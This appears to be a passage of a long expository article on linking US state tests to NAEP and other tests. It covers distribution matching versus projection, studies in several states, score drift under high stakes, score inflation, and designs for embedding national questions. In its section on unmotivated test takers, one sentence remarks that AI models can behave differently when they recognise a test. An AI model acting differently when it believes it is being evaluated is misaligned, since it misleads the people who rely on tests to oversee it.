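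Gary Phillips, who oversaw the project at the statistics agency, told Education Week that the agency had not ranked the states because "there's too much error in the data". Johnson and Siegendorf also warned against using the predicted scores to compare one state with another. Two more states, Missouri and Oregon, gave TIMSS to their eighth-graders in 1997, and Johnson reported that their results were within the expected margin of error.

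The link for fourth-graders, which was not ready when the linkage committee wrote its report, turned out worse. The National Center for Education Statistics' *2000 NAEP--1999, TIMSS Linking Report* (2005) acknowledged that this link had failed. The predicted results for both Colorado and Minnesota were considerably higher than the actual ones, and nobody established why. The favourable evidence therefore covers one grade in three states, and the fourth-grade link failed in one of those states.

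### Why a state's percentage is easier to predict than a student's score

The eighth-grade results from Minnesota and Iowa are compatible because a state's percentage depends on how many students reach a level, not on which ones. Suppose 30 out of 100 students reach the proficient level on test X and 30 reach it on test Y, but only 20 reach it on both. Both tests give a share of 30 percent, but they classify 20 students differently, with 10 proficient only on X and 10 only on Y.

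Distribution matching sets the minimum score on one test so that, in the group that supplied the data, the same percentage of students reach it as reach the minimum on the other test. The percentages would match even for Johnson's two unrelated tests, where a student's score on one was almost useless for predicting their score on the other.

Disagreement about individuals is usually greatest for small groups at the extremes. If scores on two tests follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8, about 44 percent of the students in the top tenth on one test fall outside the top tenth on the other. For the top 2 percent, the figure is about 58 percent. Few students reach NAEP's advanced level, so frequent disagreement there is expected even when two tests are closely related.

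Another advantage of averages is that random errors mostly cancel out. If a link's errors for individual students are independent and have an SD of 20 points, the error in the average of 2,500 students has an SD of only 0.4 points (20 ÷ √2,500).

Errors that a whole group shares do not cancel out. The National Academies distinguished between a link's accuracy, which improves as more students supply data, and its consistency across groups, which depends on the tests and on what the students have been taught. Ercikan's links were accurate to within a few points but differed across groups by as much as 20 points.

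A link can predict a state's results well only if scores on the two tests are related in much the same way among that state's students as in the group whose data were used to create the link. The relationship was similar enough among Minnesota's eighth-graders, but the prediction failed for its fourth-graders. Researchers discovered the failure only because the state had given both tests.

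## Links made by giving the same students both tests

When the same students take both tests, researchers can calculate the correlation between the tests and don't have to assume that two groups of students are equivalent. Several researchers tried this design because distribution matching had given disappointing results. It produced the most successful link between commercial tests and the clearest evidence against reporting individual NAEP scores.

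### Collecting pairs of scores

The design has its own problems, according to the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999). Students may be tired when they start the second test, or the first may contain hints about the second. If the tests are months apart, students may also learn something in between. Researchers can partly offset the first two problems by giving half the students the tests in the opposite order.

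A cheaper alternative uses a third test, C, as an anchor. One group takes A and C, another takes B and C, and the results on C show whether one group is stronger. But C has to cover the same content as A and B. Researchers also cannot calculate the correlation between A and B, because nobody takes both.

A correlation below 1 can come from measurement error, from differences in what the tests measure, or from both. Researchers who know the tests' reliabilities can separate the two causes by estimating what the correlation would be without measurement error:

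correlation between true scores = r ÷ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose scores on two tests correlate at 0.81. If each test has a reliability of 0.90, the true scores correlate at 0.90, so the tests measure somewhat different skills. If each has a reliability of only 0.81, the true scores correlate at 1, and measurement error alone explains why the observed correlation is lower.

Connecticut came close to this second case. Researchers there linked the state's mathematics test to the Metropolitan Achievement Test, a commercial test they chose because it matched the state's curriculum better than the alternative. The National Research Council reported that the two tests correlated as highly as their reliabilities allowed. However, the researchers did not publish results for separate groups of students, so the study is weak evidence that the link would work for every group.

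### How wrong a projected score can be

Students' actual scores on test Y are scattered around their projected scores, and the SD of the errors depends on the correlation:

SD of errors = S(Y) × √(1 − r²)

The prediction errors shrink to zero as the correlation rises to 1. At a correlation of 0, they are as large as the spread of scores on test Y, so the first test is useless as a predictor.

When Virginia switched from the Iowa Tests to the Stanford test, for example, a representative sample of 596 students took both, and their eighth-grade mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.81. The errors in projecting Stanford scores from Iowa scores therefore have an SD of √(1 − 0.81²), or about 0.59 of the SD of Stanford scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95 percent of students score within 1.96 times that amount, or about 1.15 SD, of their projected score. For a student projected to score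 exactly at the average, that range runs from the 13th to the 87th percentile.

The table shows how slowly the error shrinks as the correlation rises. The figures in the last column apply when both sets of scores follow bell curves and the passing score on each test is the median.

| Correlation | SD of errors | 95 percent interval | Students who pass one test but fail the other |
|---|---|---|---|
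| 0.70 | 0.71 SD | ±1.40 SD | 25% |
| 0.81 | 0.59 SD | ±1.15 SD | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 SD | ±0.85 SD | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 SD | ±0.61 SD | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 SD | ±0.28 SD | 5% |

Some of this error would exist even if the test stayed the same. If a test has a reliability of 0.90, scores on two forms of it have a correlation of 0.90, so a student's score on one form predicts the other only to within 0.85 SD. If the Stanford test had that reliability, predicting from the Iowa test instead widened the interval from ±0.85 to ±1.15 SD. The National Research Council's *Challenges of Linking to NAEP* (1999) recommended comparing the margins of error before and after linking in this way, to keep the problem in perspective.

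Virginia also used the link to predict its 1996–97 Stanford results from the previous year's Iowa scores. The prediction was close for the state as a whole, but its accuracy varied substantially among districts. Different students took the tests in the two years, so some of that variation may reflect real differences between year groups rather than a fault in the link.

### Why projected scores bunch toward the average

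Projected scores are less spread out than real ones. Their SD is r × S(Y), so with Virginia's correlation it would be only 81 percent of the SD of actual scores. As a result, projections put too few students in the top and bottom bands. If scores follow a bell curve and 10 percent of students score above some high mark on test Y, only about 6 percent will have projected scores above it. For a mark that 2 percent of students reach, the figure is about 0.6 percent. If 30 percent of students are below the basic level, only about 26 percent will have projected scores below it.

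Each projected score is the best single guess for that student, but it is a mistake to count the guesses as if they were real scores. To estimate how many students in a state are in the top band, a statistician should add up each student's probability of being there. For example, a student whose projected score is 0.8 SD above the average has about a 21 percent chance of reaching the mark that 10 percent of students reach, so that student adds 0.21 to the total. Across all the students, the probabilities add up to 10 percent of the students.

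A state would therefore need one method for reporting individual scores and another for reporting percentages, and the two sets of results would not agree. If a state sent each family a letter with their child's projected NAEP level and also published the percentage of students at each level, the letters would include fewer "advanced" students than the published percentage implied. The National Research Council accepted that regression made statistical sense here but warned that it caused problems when officials used the results for policy.

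### The Anchor Test Study

The most successful link between different commercial tests dates from 1972 and 1973. Congress wanted to evaluate Title I, the federal programme of aid for schools with many poor children, but the schools used different reading tests. The Anchor Test Study linked eight of them, which made up almost 90 percent of the reading tests states were using. The researchers chose reading because it was central to Title I and they expected it to be easier to link than other subjects.

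About 200,000 students took part in the phase of the study that set new national norms. In 21 groups of about 5,000 students, each student took two tests so that researchers could link them. The researchers then put all eight tests on the scale of the Metropolitan Achievement Test by distribution matching. Bianchini and Loret (1974) published the resulting tables in *Anchor Test Study*, which let teachers of grades 4, 5 or 6 look up a score on one test and find its equivalent on another. The full report had 34 volumes.

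The links worked reasonably well. According to the National Research Council, they produced comparable scores for vocabulary and reading comprehension, and the relationships between the tests were similar for boys and girls. But the relationships differed between racial groups, so even the links between these closely related tests lacked population invariance.

The Council's summary also describes the scale as accurate for individuals but less so for schools and districts, the reverse of the usual pattern. This may be because students in the same school share a curriculum, and often a racial background, so the link's errors for them tend not to cancel out when their scores are averaged. An error of a few points is small compared with the measurement error in one child's score, but it can be larger than all the other errors in a school's average.

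The tables were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed. The eight editions in the study dated from 1964 to 1971, and each new edition needed a new link. The National Academies expected that repeating the study in the 1990s would cost substantially more than the original, because tests had become more varied and changed more often. The result might also have been worse, since many experts doubted that California could link its schools' tests in the same way, partly because the newer tests differed more in content and format than the reading tests of the 1970s.

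The Anchor Test Study shows that researchers can link different tests when the tests are similar enough and the sample is large enough. Its eight tests were all commercial reading tests for the same grades, whereas Congress asked in 1997 about the full range of state and commercial tests.

### North Carolina's link to NAEP

North Carolina tested its students every year and wanted to know how they would have done on NAEP in the years when NAEP did not test them. *Projecting to the NAEP Scale* (Williams, Billeaud and colleagues, 1995) used projection to estimate this for eighth-grade mathematics. The researchers gave 2,824 students in 99 schools a short form of the state test and two blocks of NAEP questions. Some students answered the NAEP questions first and others the state's, and the order affected their scores. The state test followed North Carolina's curriculum closely but did not closely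 match NAEP.

The National Research Council reported that the link between North Carolina's state test and NAEP could predict the state's NAEP average and quartiles with only modest error. But separate links for two ethnic groups differed by about 0.28 standard deviations, or 8 to 10 NAEP points.

Regression itself may have caused some of this gap. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill with a reliability of 0.85, and the averages of two groups differ by 0.8 SD. An unusually high or low score is partly luck, so a separate regression for each group pulls its predictions toward that group's own average. Two students from different groups with the same score on the first test would then get predictions that differ by (1 − 0.85) × 0.8 = 0.12 SD.

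The linkage committee allowed for this effect. It also noted that a state would in practice use one combined link, so the relevant error is the difference between a group's own link and the combined one. That error still averaged at least 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 3 to 7 NAEP points, which the committee thought could mislead people.

These errors largely cancel out in a statewide average if the state has the same mix of students as the sample, but not in a district where most students belong to one group. Williams and colleagues also used their equation to estimate averages for North Carolina's school districts, and these varied about as much as state averages had on the 1992 NAEP. Errors in the link are unlikely to explain most of the differences that large, but they could easily put two districts with similar averages in the wrong order.

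Researchers can reduce the bias by including students' ethnicity in the regression. This can improve the predictions for groups, but two children of different ethnicities who gave the same answers would then receive different NAEP scores. The National Research Council noted that researchers generally did not use such projections for individual scores. According to Linn and colleagues, a 1998 paper on the North Carolina link listed the choice of such additional information among the main problems with using it.

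### One student's NAEP score in four states

Donald McLaughlin's 1998 study tested whether state scores could be used to give each student a NAEP score, the use that most interested Congress. He obtained state mathematics scores for students in four states who had also taken the 1996 NAEP. This gave him a grade 4 sample and a grade 8 sample from each state, eight in all, with 1,852 to 2,444 students in each. Because the students had taken both tests in the ordinary way, his results also reflected the real differences between the tests in timing, conditions and consequences.

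Linn and colleagues reported that the correlations were above 0.75 in three of the states and lower in the fourth. McLaughlin split the error in a student's projected NAEP score into two parts. The measurement error in NAEP itself had an SD of 9 or 10 points in three states and 12.5 in the other. The prediction error, which came from the link, had an SD of 16 to 20 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so SDs of 10 and 18 points give a total of about 21. McLaughlin's own estimates of the total were between 18 and 22.

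The 95 percent interval for one student was therefore 71 to 86 points wide. Without the state score, it would have been about 118 to 137 points wide. But NAEP's achievement levels are much narrower. In the early 1990s, the proficient level in eighth-grade mathematics ran from 294 to 331, a width of 37 points. If a student's projected score was 312, near the middle of that range, and the total error was 18 to 22 points, the chance that NAEP would also have placed the student at the proficient level was only 60 to 70 percent. The chance was lower for students closer to the boundaries.

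McLaughlin concluded that states could not use the links to report individual scores, "no matter how reliable the state assessment". In all four states, he found that students with the same state score had different projected NAEP scores depending on their school district and whether they belonged to a minority. The links were good enough for the averages of large groups. He later got similar results for NAEP reading in six other states.

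NAEP's short booklets are only part of the problem. The linkage committee suggested a six-block form for experiments, which would have been at least twice as long. Doubling a test's length roughly halves the variance of its measurement error, so an error SD of 10 points would fall to about 7. With a prediction error of 18 points, the 95 percent interval would narrow only from about 81 points to 76.

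### Two links to the same international test

Researchers also linked NAEP to the International Assessment of Educational Progress (IAEP), which tested 13-year-olds in mathematics in 20 countries in 1991. They wanted to estimate how many students in other countries would reach NAEP's achievement levels. Two teams used different methods, so comparing their results shows how much the choice of method matters.

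Albert Beaton and Eugenio Gonzalez had no students who had taken both tests, so they matched the mean and SD of American students' scores. Peter Pashley and Gary Phillips used projection, with data from 1,609 American eighth-graders who took both tests in 1992. Linn and Kiplinger compared the two sets of estimates:

| Country | Average share of IAEP questions answered correctly | Estimated share at NAEP's proficient level or above, by distribution matching | Same estimate by projection |
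|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 55% | 10.7% | 10.4–13.0% |
| South Korea | 73% | 52.2% | 38.2–43.1% |
| Taiwan | 73% | 54.1% | 34.6–39.3% |

The methods agreed for Spain, whose average equaled that of the United States, but not for the two strongest countries. The gap was even larger at the advanced level, which 24.4 percent of Taiwanese students reached as estimated by distribution matching and 5.3 to 7.5 percent as estimated by projection. *Study Shows Tests Can Be Linked To Make Comparisons* (Viadero, 1993) gave a lower projected range for South Korea, 34 to 39 percent at the proficient level or above, which would widen the disagreement there further.

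Projection pulls scores toward the American average and distribution matching does not, which explains the pattern. The teams also used NAEP data from different years, so the choice of formula may not explain the whole gap.

Neither estimate is clearly better. Projection is more accurate for American students, because a very high score in the United States is likely to include some good luck. The same score in Korea is closer to the national average and less likely to be due to luck, so a formula based on American students may lower Korean scores too much. Distribution matching avoids this problem but treats the tests as if they measured the same thing. No one could check either estimate directly because, as Pashley told Viadero, "no one in Korea has actually taken the NAEP". He called the work "strictly experimental".

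Researchers could check the projection against actual NAEP results for the United States. The National Research Council reported that the predicted shares of American students at each achievement level were within 1 to 3 percentage points of the actual shares, a difference of 0.01 to 0.10 standard deviations, which the committee considered very close for two different tests. But American students had also supplied the data for the link, so the check is little evidence of how well it worked for Korea or Taiwan.

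### How to judge a link

The National Research Council's linkage committee recommended judging a link by whether it leads to the same interpretations as the second test would have. It advised developers to start by stating what the link is for, including whether they will compare students or groups, which groups, and how long they will use the link.

They should then set a target for accuracy. For comparing two districts that use different tests, the committee gave the example of a standard error below 0.05 SD for the converted average. North Carolina's link would probably miss this target in a district where most students belonged to one ethnic group, since the bias alone could be 0.1 to 0.2 SD. The committee's other example was classifying at least 95 percent of students correctly as above or below NAEP's proficient level. If "correctly" means matching the result a student would get on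 NAEP, this target is very hard to meet. With a cutoff near the median, it requires a correlation of about 0.99 between the two sets of scores, and even two forms of one test with a reliability of 0.90 would classify about 14 percent of students differently.

Once they have the data, researchers should look for unusual scores that could distort the link and check whether the relationship between the tests is a straight line. They should estimate each test's reliability and the correlation between true scores, which helps show whether the tests measure the same thing. They should also compute the link separately for every group that matters and see how far the results differ at each score. This requires a large enough sample of each group, and the committee thought it especially hard for individual scores, because a link for individuals has to hold despite differences in students' preparation,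 motivation and what their schools have taught them.

A link can pass the statistical checks and still be misleading. A link between a military aptitude test and NAEP was very precise but gave implausibly low results, probably because the recruits had no reason to try hard on NAEP. The committee therefore wanted researchers to compare the conditions under which the two tests were taken as well as the scores, and to have subject experts compare the content.

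Finally, researchers should collect new data later, because links that look good at first often fail soon afterward. Some test publishers now do this routinely. For example, NWEA first linked its MAP Growth test to North Carolina's state tests in 2014. NWEA's *Linking Study Report* (2021) lists updates in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The 2020 and 2021 updates used new student data after the state had changed its mathematics and reading tests. NWEA's *Predicting Performance on the North Carolina End-of-Grade (NC EOG) Assessments* (2025) updates the link again.

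## How stakes change scores and wear links out

A link that is accurate when researchers make it can become wrong even if neither test changes. A common cause is a difference in stakes, the consequences of a result for the people who take the test or are held responsible for the results. Students may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Teachers shift their lessons toward the test that counts for their school. Officials who can choose among tests have a reason to pick the one that makes their students look best.

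### Test takers with no reason to try

The US armed forces use a set of 10 tests, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), to decide who may enlist. *Linking to a Large-Scale Assessment* (Bloxom, Pashley and colleagues, 1995) used projection to link the ASVAB to NAEP, in order to compare applicants' mathematics with that of 12th-graders across the country. The data came from 8,239 applicants who took both tests in 1992, knowing that only the ASVAB counted.

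The link passed its statistical checks. Separate links for low-scoring and high-scoring applicants gave very similar results, and the National Research Council put the discrepancy between the link and NAEP at about 0.02 SD, or less than one NAEP point. But the applicants placed much lower under the link than under the ASVAB's own norms, which represented all Americans aged 17 to 23. The researchers suspected that the applicants had not tried hard on the NAEP questions.

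This problem would not show up in the link's precision. If every applicant scored 15 points lower on NAEP than they could have, the regression would predict NAEP scores that were 15 points too low, but its margin of error would not increase. Bloxom and colleagues found that projection was about as accurate as NAEP's own method of estimating scores, but warned that both methods might have underestimated the applicants' proficiency because both relied on the same answers.

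NAEP has no consequences for ordinary students either, but low effort doesn't change groups' relative positions if every group holds back equally. The 12th-graders in the national sample had little reason to try hard, so low effort can explain the military results only if the applicants tried even less. The researchers inferred this from the mismatch with the norms, so it is plausible but not proven. AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, though for other reasons.

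### Teaching toward the test that counts

Kentucky began a new state testing programme in 1992. Schools could earn cash rewards for their results or come under state supervision, according to Harp (1995), in *Ky. Student Assessments Called ‘Seriously Flawed’*. Scores rose quickly on the state's tests but not on NAEP. Lee, McIntire and Coladarci (2004), in *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI*, compared the shares of students who reached the proficient level in mathematics, as each test defined it:

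| Grade and test | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, state test | 5% | 14% |
| Grade 4, NAEP | 13% | 16% |
| Grade 8, state test | 13% | 28% |
| Grade 8, NAEP | 14% | 16% |

On a common scale, the gains on the state test were about four times as large as those on NAEP in grade 4 and six times as large in grade 8. Neither NAEP gain was statistically significant.

The grade 8 figures show how a link goes out of date. In 1992, nearly the same share of students reached the proficient level on both tests. Distribution matching would therefore have equated NAEP's minimum score for proficiency with a score just below the state's minimum. By 1996, 28 percent of students reached the state's minimum, so the 1992 link would have predicted that at least 28 percent were proficient on NAEP, but the actual figure was 16 percent.

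The formula failed because it described the relationship between the two tests in 1992, which later changed. As teachers spent more time on what the state test covered, their students earned higher state scores. NAEP scores rose only as much as the new lessons also helped with NAEP's questions, so a given state score corresponded to a lower NAEP score than before. As the National Research Council put it, the state test becomes "in effect, easier for each successive cohort of students", while NAEP stays about as hard.

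Kentucky's education department had linked its test to NAEP. It reported results in four categories (novice, apprentice, proficient and distinguished) and looked for the NAEP scores that would divide students in the same proportions. The National Research Council called the relationship between the tests modest. The correlations between schools' average mathematics scores on the two tests were 0.74 in grade 4, 0.78 in grade 8 and 0.79 in grade 12, considerably lower than is usual for equated tests. These correlations suggest that the link was weak to begin with, but they don't measure drift. If every student in the state gained the same number of points on the state test alone, the correlations would stay the same even though the link would become wrong.

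In Connecticut, the link between the state test and the commercial Metropolitan Achievement Test shifted somewhat within two years, even though the two tests had correlated as highly as their reliabilities allowed. The researchers expected it to keep shifting, because teachers were fitting their lessons to the state's standards, which the state test matched more closely than the commercial test did. North Carolina's link to NAEP had worked reasonably well for state averages, but scores there also rose somewhat more on the state test than on NAEP. The linkage committee concluded that a link made around the time a state introduces rewards or penalties will overestimate later NAEP results.

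### Score inflation and more innocent explanations

Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the skill a test is meant to measure. The handbook chapter *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists it among the unintended effects of holding schools and teachers to account for test scores, along with cheating and two ways of narrowing the curriculum, reallocation and coaching. Reallocation moves teaching time toward the content that the test covers, and coaching drills students in the test's formats and recurring features.

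Reallocation can make a link inaccurate even when students learn something useful. In the earlier invented example, test X has 30 arithmetic questions and 10 algebra questions, while test Y has 10 and 30. Suppose only test X counts, and teachers move some lessons from algebra to arithmetic. The average student improves from 70 to 80 percent correct in arithmetic and falls from 60 to 55 percent in algebra. The average score on test X rises from 27 to 29.5, but on test Y it falls from 25 to 24.5. A link made before the change would wrongly predict a rise on test Y.

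Whether the gain on test X is inflated depends on what the test is for. If the state wants schools to emphasize arithmetic, the test has correctly measured a real gain. But if officials present the score as a measure of mathematics in general, they exaggerate the progress. A gap between a state test and NAEP therefore doesn't prove inflation, since some of it may come from teachers doing what the state asked.

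Teachers' accounts support the view that Kentucky's score gains were inflated. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. The answers to such surveys depend on how the questions are worded. Koretz and Hamilton (2003) tried several types of question in *Teachers’ responses to high-stakes testing and the validity of gains*, and the most promising asked teachers about actual test items, including some from tests other than the high-stakes one.

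Experts also doubted the state's tests themselves. Harp reported that a panel commissioned by the legislature had found the results misleading and too unreliable for deciding which schools deserved rewards or penalties. In 1998 Education Week obtained a draft of another review, in which the reviewers said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the system.

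Changes to the state's assessment, rather than teaching, may explain some of Kentucky's gap. The state dropped multiple-choice questions during this period, which made scores from different years harder to compare. Its mathematics index for grades 7 and 8 had its biggest rise in 1995, from 31.4 to 48.9, the same year the state stopped counting portfolios of students' work in the index.

Maine's results show how much a change of format might matter. Lee and colleagues found that the state's fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.39 SD on the state test between 1992 and 1996, but by only 0.03 SD on NAEP. The state had switched entirely to written answers in 1995 and held that year's reported scores at the 1994 level. Scores rose 60 points on the state's scale over the four years, 45 of them in 1996, then fell 10 points the following year. Students' knowledge rarely changes that abruptly,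 so a faulty link between the old and new versions of the test is a likely cause.

NAEP averages can also rise without any learning if more low-scoring students are excluded from the test. NAEP would then exaggerate a state's progress, and the gap between NAEP and the state test would look smaller than it should. Lauress Wise examined fourth-grade results in Kentucky, where excluded students made up 3.9 percent of the total in 1994 and a larger share in 1998. Wise used the excluded students' state scores to estimate how they would have done on NAEP.

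### State and NAEP trends since 2009

The linkage committee had evidence of drift from only a few states. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) provides far more. It compares changes in scores on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, usually over two-year periods, for reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 in all 50 states and Washington, DC.

The researchers could use 750 of 1,428 possible state trends. In more than a third of all cases, the state had changed its test or the minimum scores for its achievement levels during the period, which would also have made any existing link to NAEP obsolete. In others, the data were inadequate. The main analysis left out another 122 trends, from 2019 to 2022, because the pandemic had caused unusually large changes and NAEP's results were three years apart.

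The researchers' model treats each observed change as a true change plus an error. NAEP's error comes mostly from sampling, since it typically tests about 1,750 students in each state, grade and subject. State tests cover nearly everyone, but their scores contain equating error. To put a new form of the test on the old scale, a state compares results on some repeated questions, and a different choice of questions would give slightly different scores. Testing more students does not remove this error.

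States do not publish the size of their equating errors, so reardon and colleagues estimated it indirectly. Within a state, changes on the state test differed more from grade to grade than changes on NAEP did. They attributed the excess variation to errors in the state tests' scales. The size of the excess implies an error with an SD of about 0.06 of a student-level SD over two years. An earlier study of one state's test found a similar figure.

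On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores every two years, or roughly 1.5 to 2 NAEP points. In the years since 2015 that the model covers, state scores rose by 0.03 SD every two years while NAEP scores fell by 0.02, so whether students appeared to be improving depended on the test. Ho (2007) found a gap of 0.08 SD in 26 states between 2003 and 2005, and Jacob (2007) found the same in four states in the 1990s. Kentucky's gap between 1992 and 1996 works out to roughly 0.12 to 0.16 SD every two years, which makes it an extreme case.

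These results confirm the linkage committee's warning about drift. At the average rate, a fixed link would overestimate a state's NAEP average by about 0.1 SD after four years. That is as large as the smaller errors the committee considered misleading in North Carolina.

But the results also show that much of the disagreement between individual trends is noise. The reliability of a two-year trend was only 0.45 for NAEP and 0.49 to 0.61 for state tests. The combined error in the two trends has an SD of about 0.07 to 0.08, larger than the average gap. So if one state's test scores rise by 0.1 SD more than its NAEP scores over two years, that is weak evidence that its schools have inflated their scores.

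After allowing for these errors, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between true state trends and true NAEP trends. The reliabilities imply that the observed trends correlate at only about 0.39, so anyone comparing published results would think the tests disagree much more than they do.

The higher figure depends heavily on the estimate of equating error and comes from only 327 pairs of trends since 2015. In a May 2026 version of the paper, before estimating that error, reardon and colleagues gave a main figure of 0.61 for those years and 0.47 for the whole period since 2009. Applying the August allowance for equating error to the August figures for the whole period gives a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.60. State and NAEP trends have been fairly closely related in recent years, but the evidence for a close relationship over the whole period is weaker.

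The model can also estimate a state's true change on NAEP from either test or both. The typical errors for the years since 2015 were:

| Basis for the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| State test's change, taken at face value | 0.087 SD |
| State test's change, minus the average gap | 0.074 SD |
| NAEP's observed change | 0.047 SD |
| State test's change, shrunk toward the average | 0.033 SD |
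| Both tests' changes, shrunk toward the average | 0.027 SD |

Shrinking pulls an extreme result toward the average, as projection does. If a state's test scores rose by 0.10 SD more than the average state's, the model would predict a NAEP change only about 0.026 SD above the average. Shrinking makes the estimate more accurate than NAEP's own observed change, which contains a lot of sampling error.

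Most of the improvement comes from the shrinking. By the model's figures, shrinking NAEP's change in the same way, without using the state test, would reduce its typical error from 0.047 to about 0.030 SD. Adding the state test reduces the error to 0.027. Combining the tests is better than using either alone, but by less than the table might suggest.

The researchers also checked whether state tests could predict changes in NAEP scores in years the model had not used. The predictions for 2022 to 2024 were typically off by about 0.030 SD. The errors for 2015 to 2017 and 2017 to 2019 were 0.048 and 0.057 SD, slightly larger than the sampling errors in NAEP's own results.

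The model cannot separate inflation from real learning that NAEP does not measure. Both would make state scores rise faster than NAEP scores and could explain why true changes varied more among states on their own tests than on NAEP. Correlations were generally lower in reading than in mathematics, and the researchers suggested that state English tests may cover skills outside NAEP's reading assessment. That difference in content could lower the correlations without any inflation.

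### Choosing the most flattering test

A link can also mislead when the people judged by it can choose their test. Many people feared this would happen under California's abandoned plan, which would have let districts pick from a list of linked tests.

An example shows how much districts might have gained by choosing their test. Suppose the links are correct for the state as a whole, but a district's results vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 NAEP points, because some tests suit its curriculum better than others. If the variations are independent and the district can tell which test suits it best, choosing between two tests raises its expected result by about 2.8 points. Choosing from eight tests raises it by about 7 points, and choosing from 40 by about 11.

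Real districts would gain less, since they could not predict their results perfectly and similar tests would tend to favour the same districts. But even a smaller advantage would reward districts for choosing a test carefully as if they had taught well. Their choices would also make the links harder to update. Distribution matching needs equivalent groups of students, but the students taking each test would come from districts that had picked it because it suited them.

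Individual test takers can also gain by choosing between linked tests that differ in reliability. Suppose two linked tests have measurement errors with SDs of 9 and 15 points, and a student's true score on both is 15 points below the passing mark. The student has about a 5 percent chance of passing the more reliable test and a 16 percent chance of passing the other. A student whose true score is 15 points above the mark is better off taking the more reliable test, where the chance of passing is about 95 percent, compared with 84 percent on the other.

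Most students cannot choose which test they take, and the National Research Council explained that this story is meant to draw attention to those who have to take the less reliable one. Schools and districts have less to gain from an unreliable test than from one that fits their curriculum, because averaging scores removes most random error but keeps any advantage their students share.

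## Putting national questions inside state tests

A link estimates how students would do on one test from their answers to another. Embedding, in which a state puts some national questions in its own test, is meant to avoid that step. Each student gets a national score from their answers to those questions.

Two efforts to put national questions inside state tests had failed by the time the embedding committee reported. Kansas planned in 1992 to embed NAEP questions in its state tests but later dropped the plan. Achieve, an independent policy organization, worked on a method for several states but abandoned it because of technical and practical difficulties, according to the National Research Council. Many states also lacked a suitable test to put the questions in. The National Research Council's *Environment for Embedding* reported that only 25 states tested both fourth-grade reading and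 eighth-grade mathematics, the two subjects Congress had asked about, in 1997–98.

### Three designs

The embedding committee compared three designs with the simplest alternative, giving every student a complete state test and a complete national test. That takes the most time, but it can produce comparable national scores if every state gives the national test under the same conditions and uses the results in similar ways.

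The National Research Council's *Three Designs for Embedding* describes a "double-duty" design, in which students take a whole national test and some of its questions also count toward their state score. State officials decide what their own test should cover, choose the commercial national test that matches it best, pick out the questions they can use, and write new ones for whatever is missing. Students answer the new questions separately, at about the same time as the national test. The national score is as good as it would be without the state questions, and students spend less time on the state's part. More than 20 states already used this design. But scores are comparable only among states that choose the same national test, and NAEP cannot serve as that test because it has no complete form that one student could take.

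The "NAEP-blocks" design adds the same three blocks of NAEP questions to every state's test. Each state keeps the blocks intact, times them separately, and follows NAEP's rules on dates, calculators and accommodations. Statisticians then use the known difficulty of each question to estimate every student's NAEP level, with a margin of error. The blocks add 45 to 75 minutes of testing, and each state has to train scorers for the written answers or hire NAEP's scoring contractor.

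Even with identical questions, the state could not use NAEP's scoring method. NAEP combines students' answers with information about their backgrounds to produce several provisional values for each student. These give good estimates for groups but are not individual scores. The state would have to score each child from that child's answers alone, so the distribution of its scores would differ from the one NAEP reports.

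The "item-bank" design gives states the most freedom. Test developers try out many questions on a national sample to estimate how hard each one is. Each state then picks as many questions as it likes that suit its curriculum and mixes them into its own test. States get well-made questions without having to write them, but calculating national scores is laborious. A state must either try out its whole test in another state a year early or analyse the results afterward. Analysing them afterward delays the scores by several months, so an eighth-grader may have started ninth grade before they arrive.

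### Why a question can become harder or easier

A context effect is a change in students' performance caused by the setting of a question. A question tends to be harder at the end of a long test than at the end of a short one because students are tired, especially if they have had to read and write a lot. A question about the Pythagorean theorem may be easier when it appears among others on the same topic, and one question can give away the answer to another. Students skip questions that need written answers more often than multiple-choice ones, and how often they skip them depends partly on where the questions appear.

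Time limits cause a similar problem. When test makers move questions, they often allow a standard number of minutes per question, although some take longer than others. Tests also differ in the aids they allow. NAEP included questions that were best answered with a calculator, while TIMSS did not, even though the two had very similar frameworks. Among state programmes, 35 allowed someone to read questions aloud to certain students and 40 allowed extra time on the same day.

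The date of the test also affects scores, because students keep learning during the school year. The embedding committee estimated that a three-month difference in test dates could change a state's average in fourth-grade reading by up to 16 NAEP points, which was the gap in 1998 between Massachusetts, ranked 5th, and Arkansas, ranked 31st. That estimate looks much too high, because the national averages for fourth- and eighth-graders were less than 50 points apart on the same scale. This is about 12 points for each year of school, which suggests an effect of roughly 4 points for three months. Even 4 points would be enough to reorder states with similar averages.

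Different dates also make it harder to keep questions secret. If one state uses a question in March and another uses it in late April, teachers in the second state may hear about it and prepare their students. Some states published all their test questions every year, and if even one state did this with the national questions, every state would need new ones. Students may also try harder on a NAEP question when it is part of a state test that counts than when it is part of NAEP itself.

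Research on context effects gave the committee reason to be cautious, but no way to predict how large the effects would be. Some effects were large, and they varied from test to test, sometimes for unknown reasons. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, noted that the 1986 reading anomaly had made NAEP much more cautious about changes that seem minor.

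NAEP's *Context Effects* reports that NAEP has since treated its estimates of question difficulty as "context-bound" and keeps questions in blocks that always appear together. When it can, NAEP also links assessments by comparing random samples from the same population rather than by relying on shared questions. Shared questions, including national questions embedded in state tests, would have to measure exactly the same thing in both settings.

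### What a short excerpt leaves out

A few questions can also misrepresent the test they come from. Even three NAEP blocks are likely to be an unbalanced sample of the assessment, and the mix of content can change the trend in scores. Excluding a separate computation test, Iowa eighth-graders' mathematics scores on the Iowa Tests rose from 1978 until the early 1990s and then stayed about level. With computation included, scores fell steadily after 1991.

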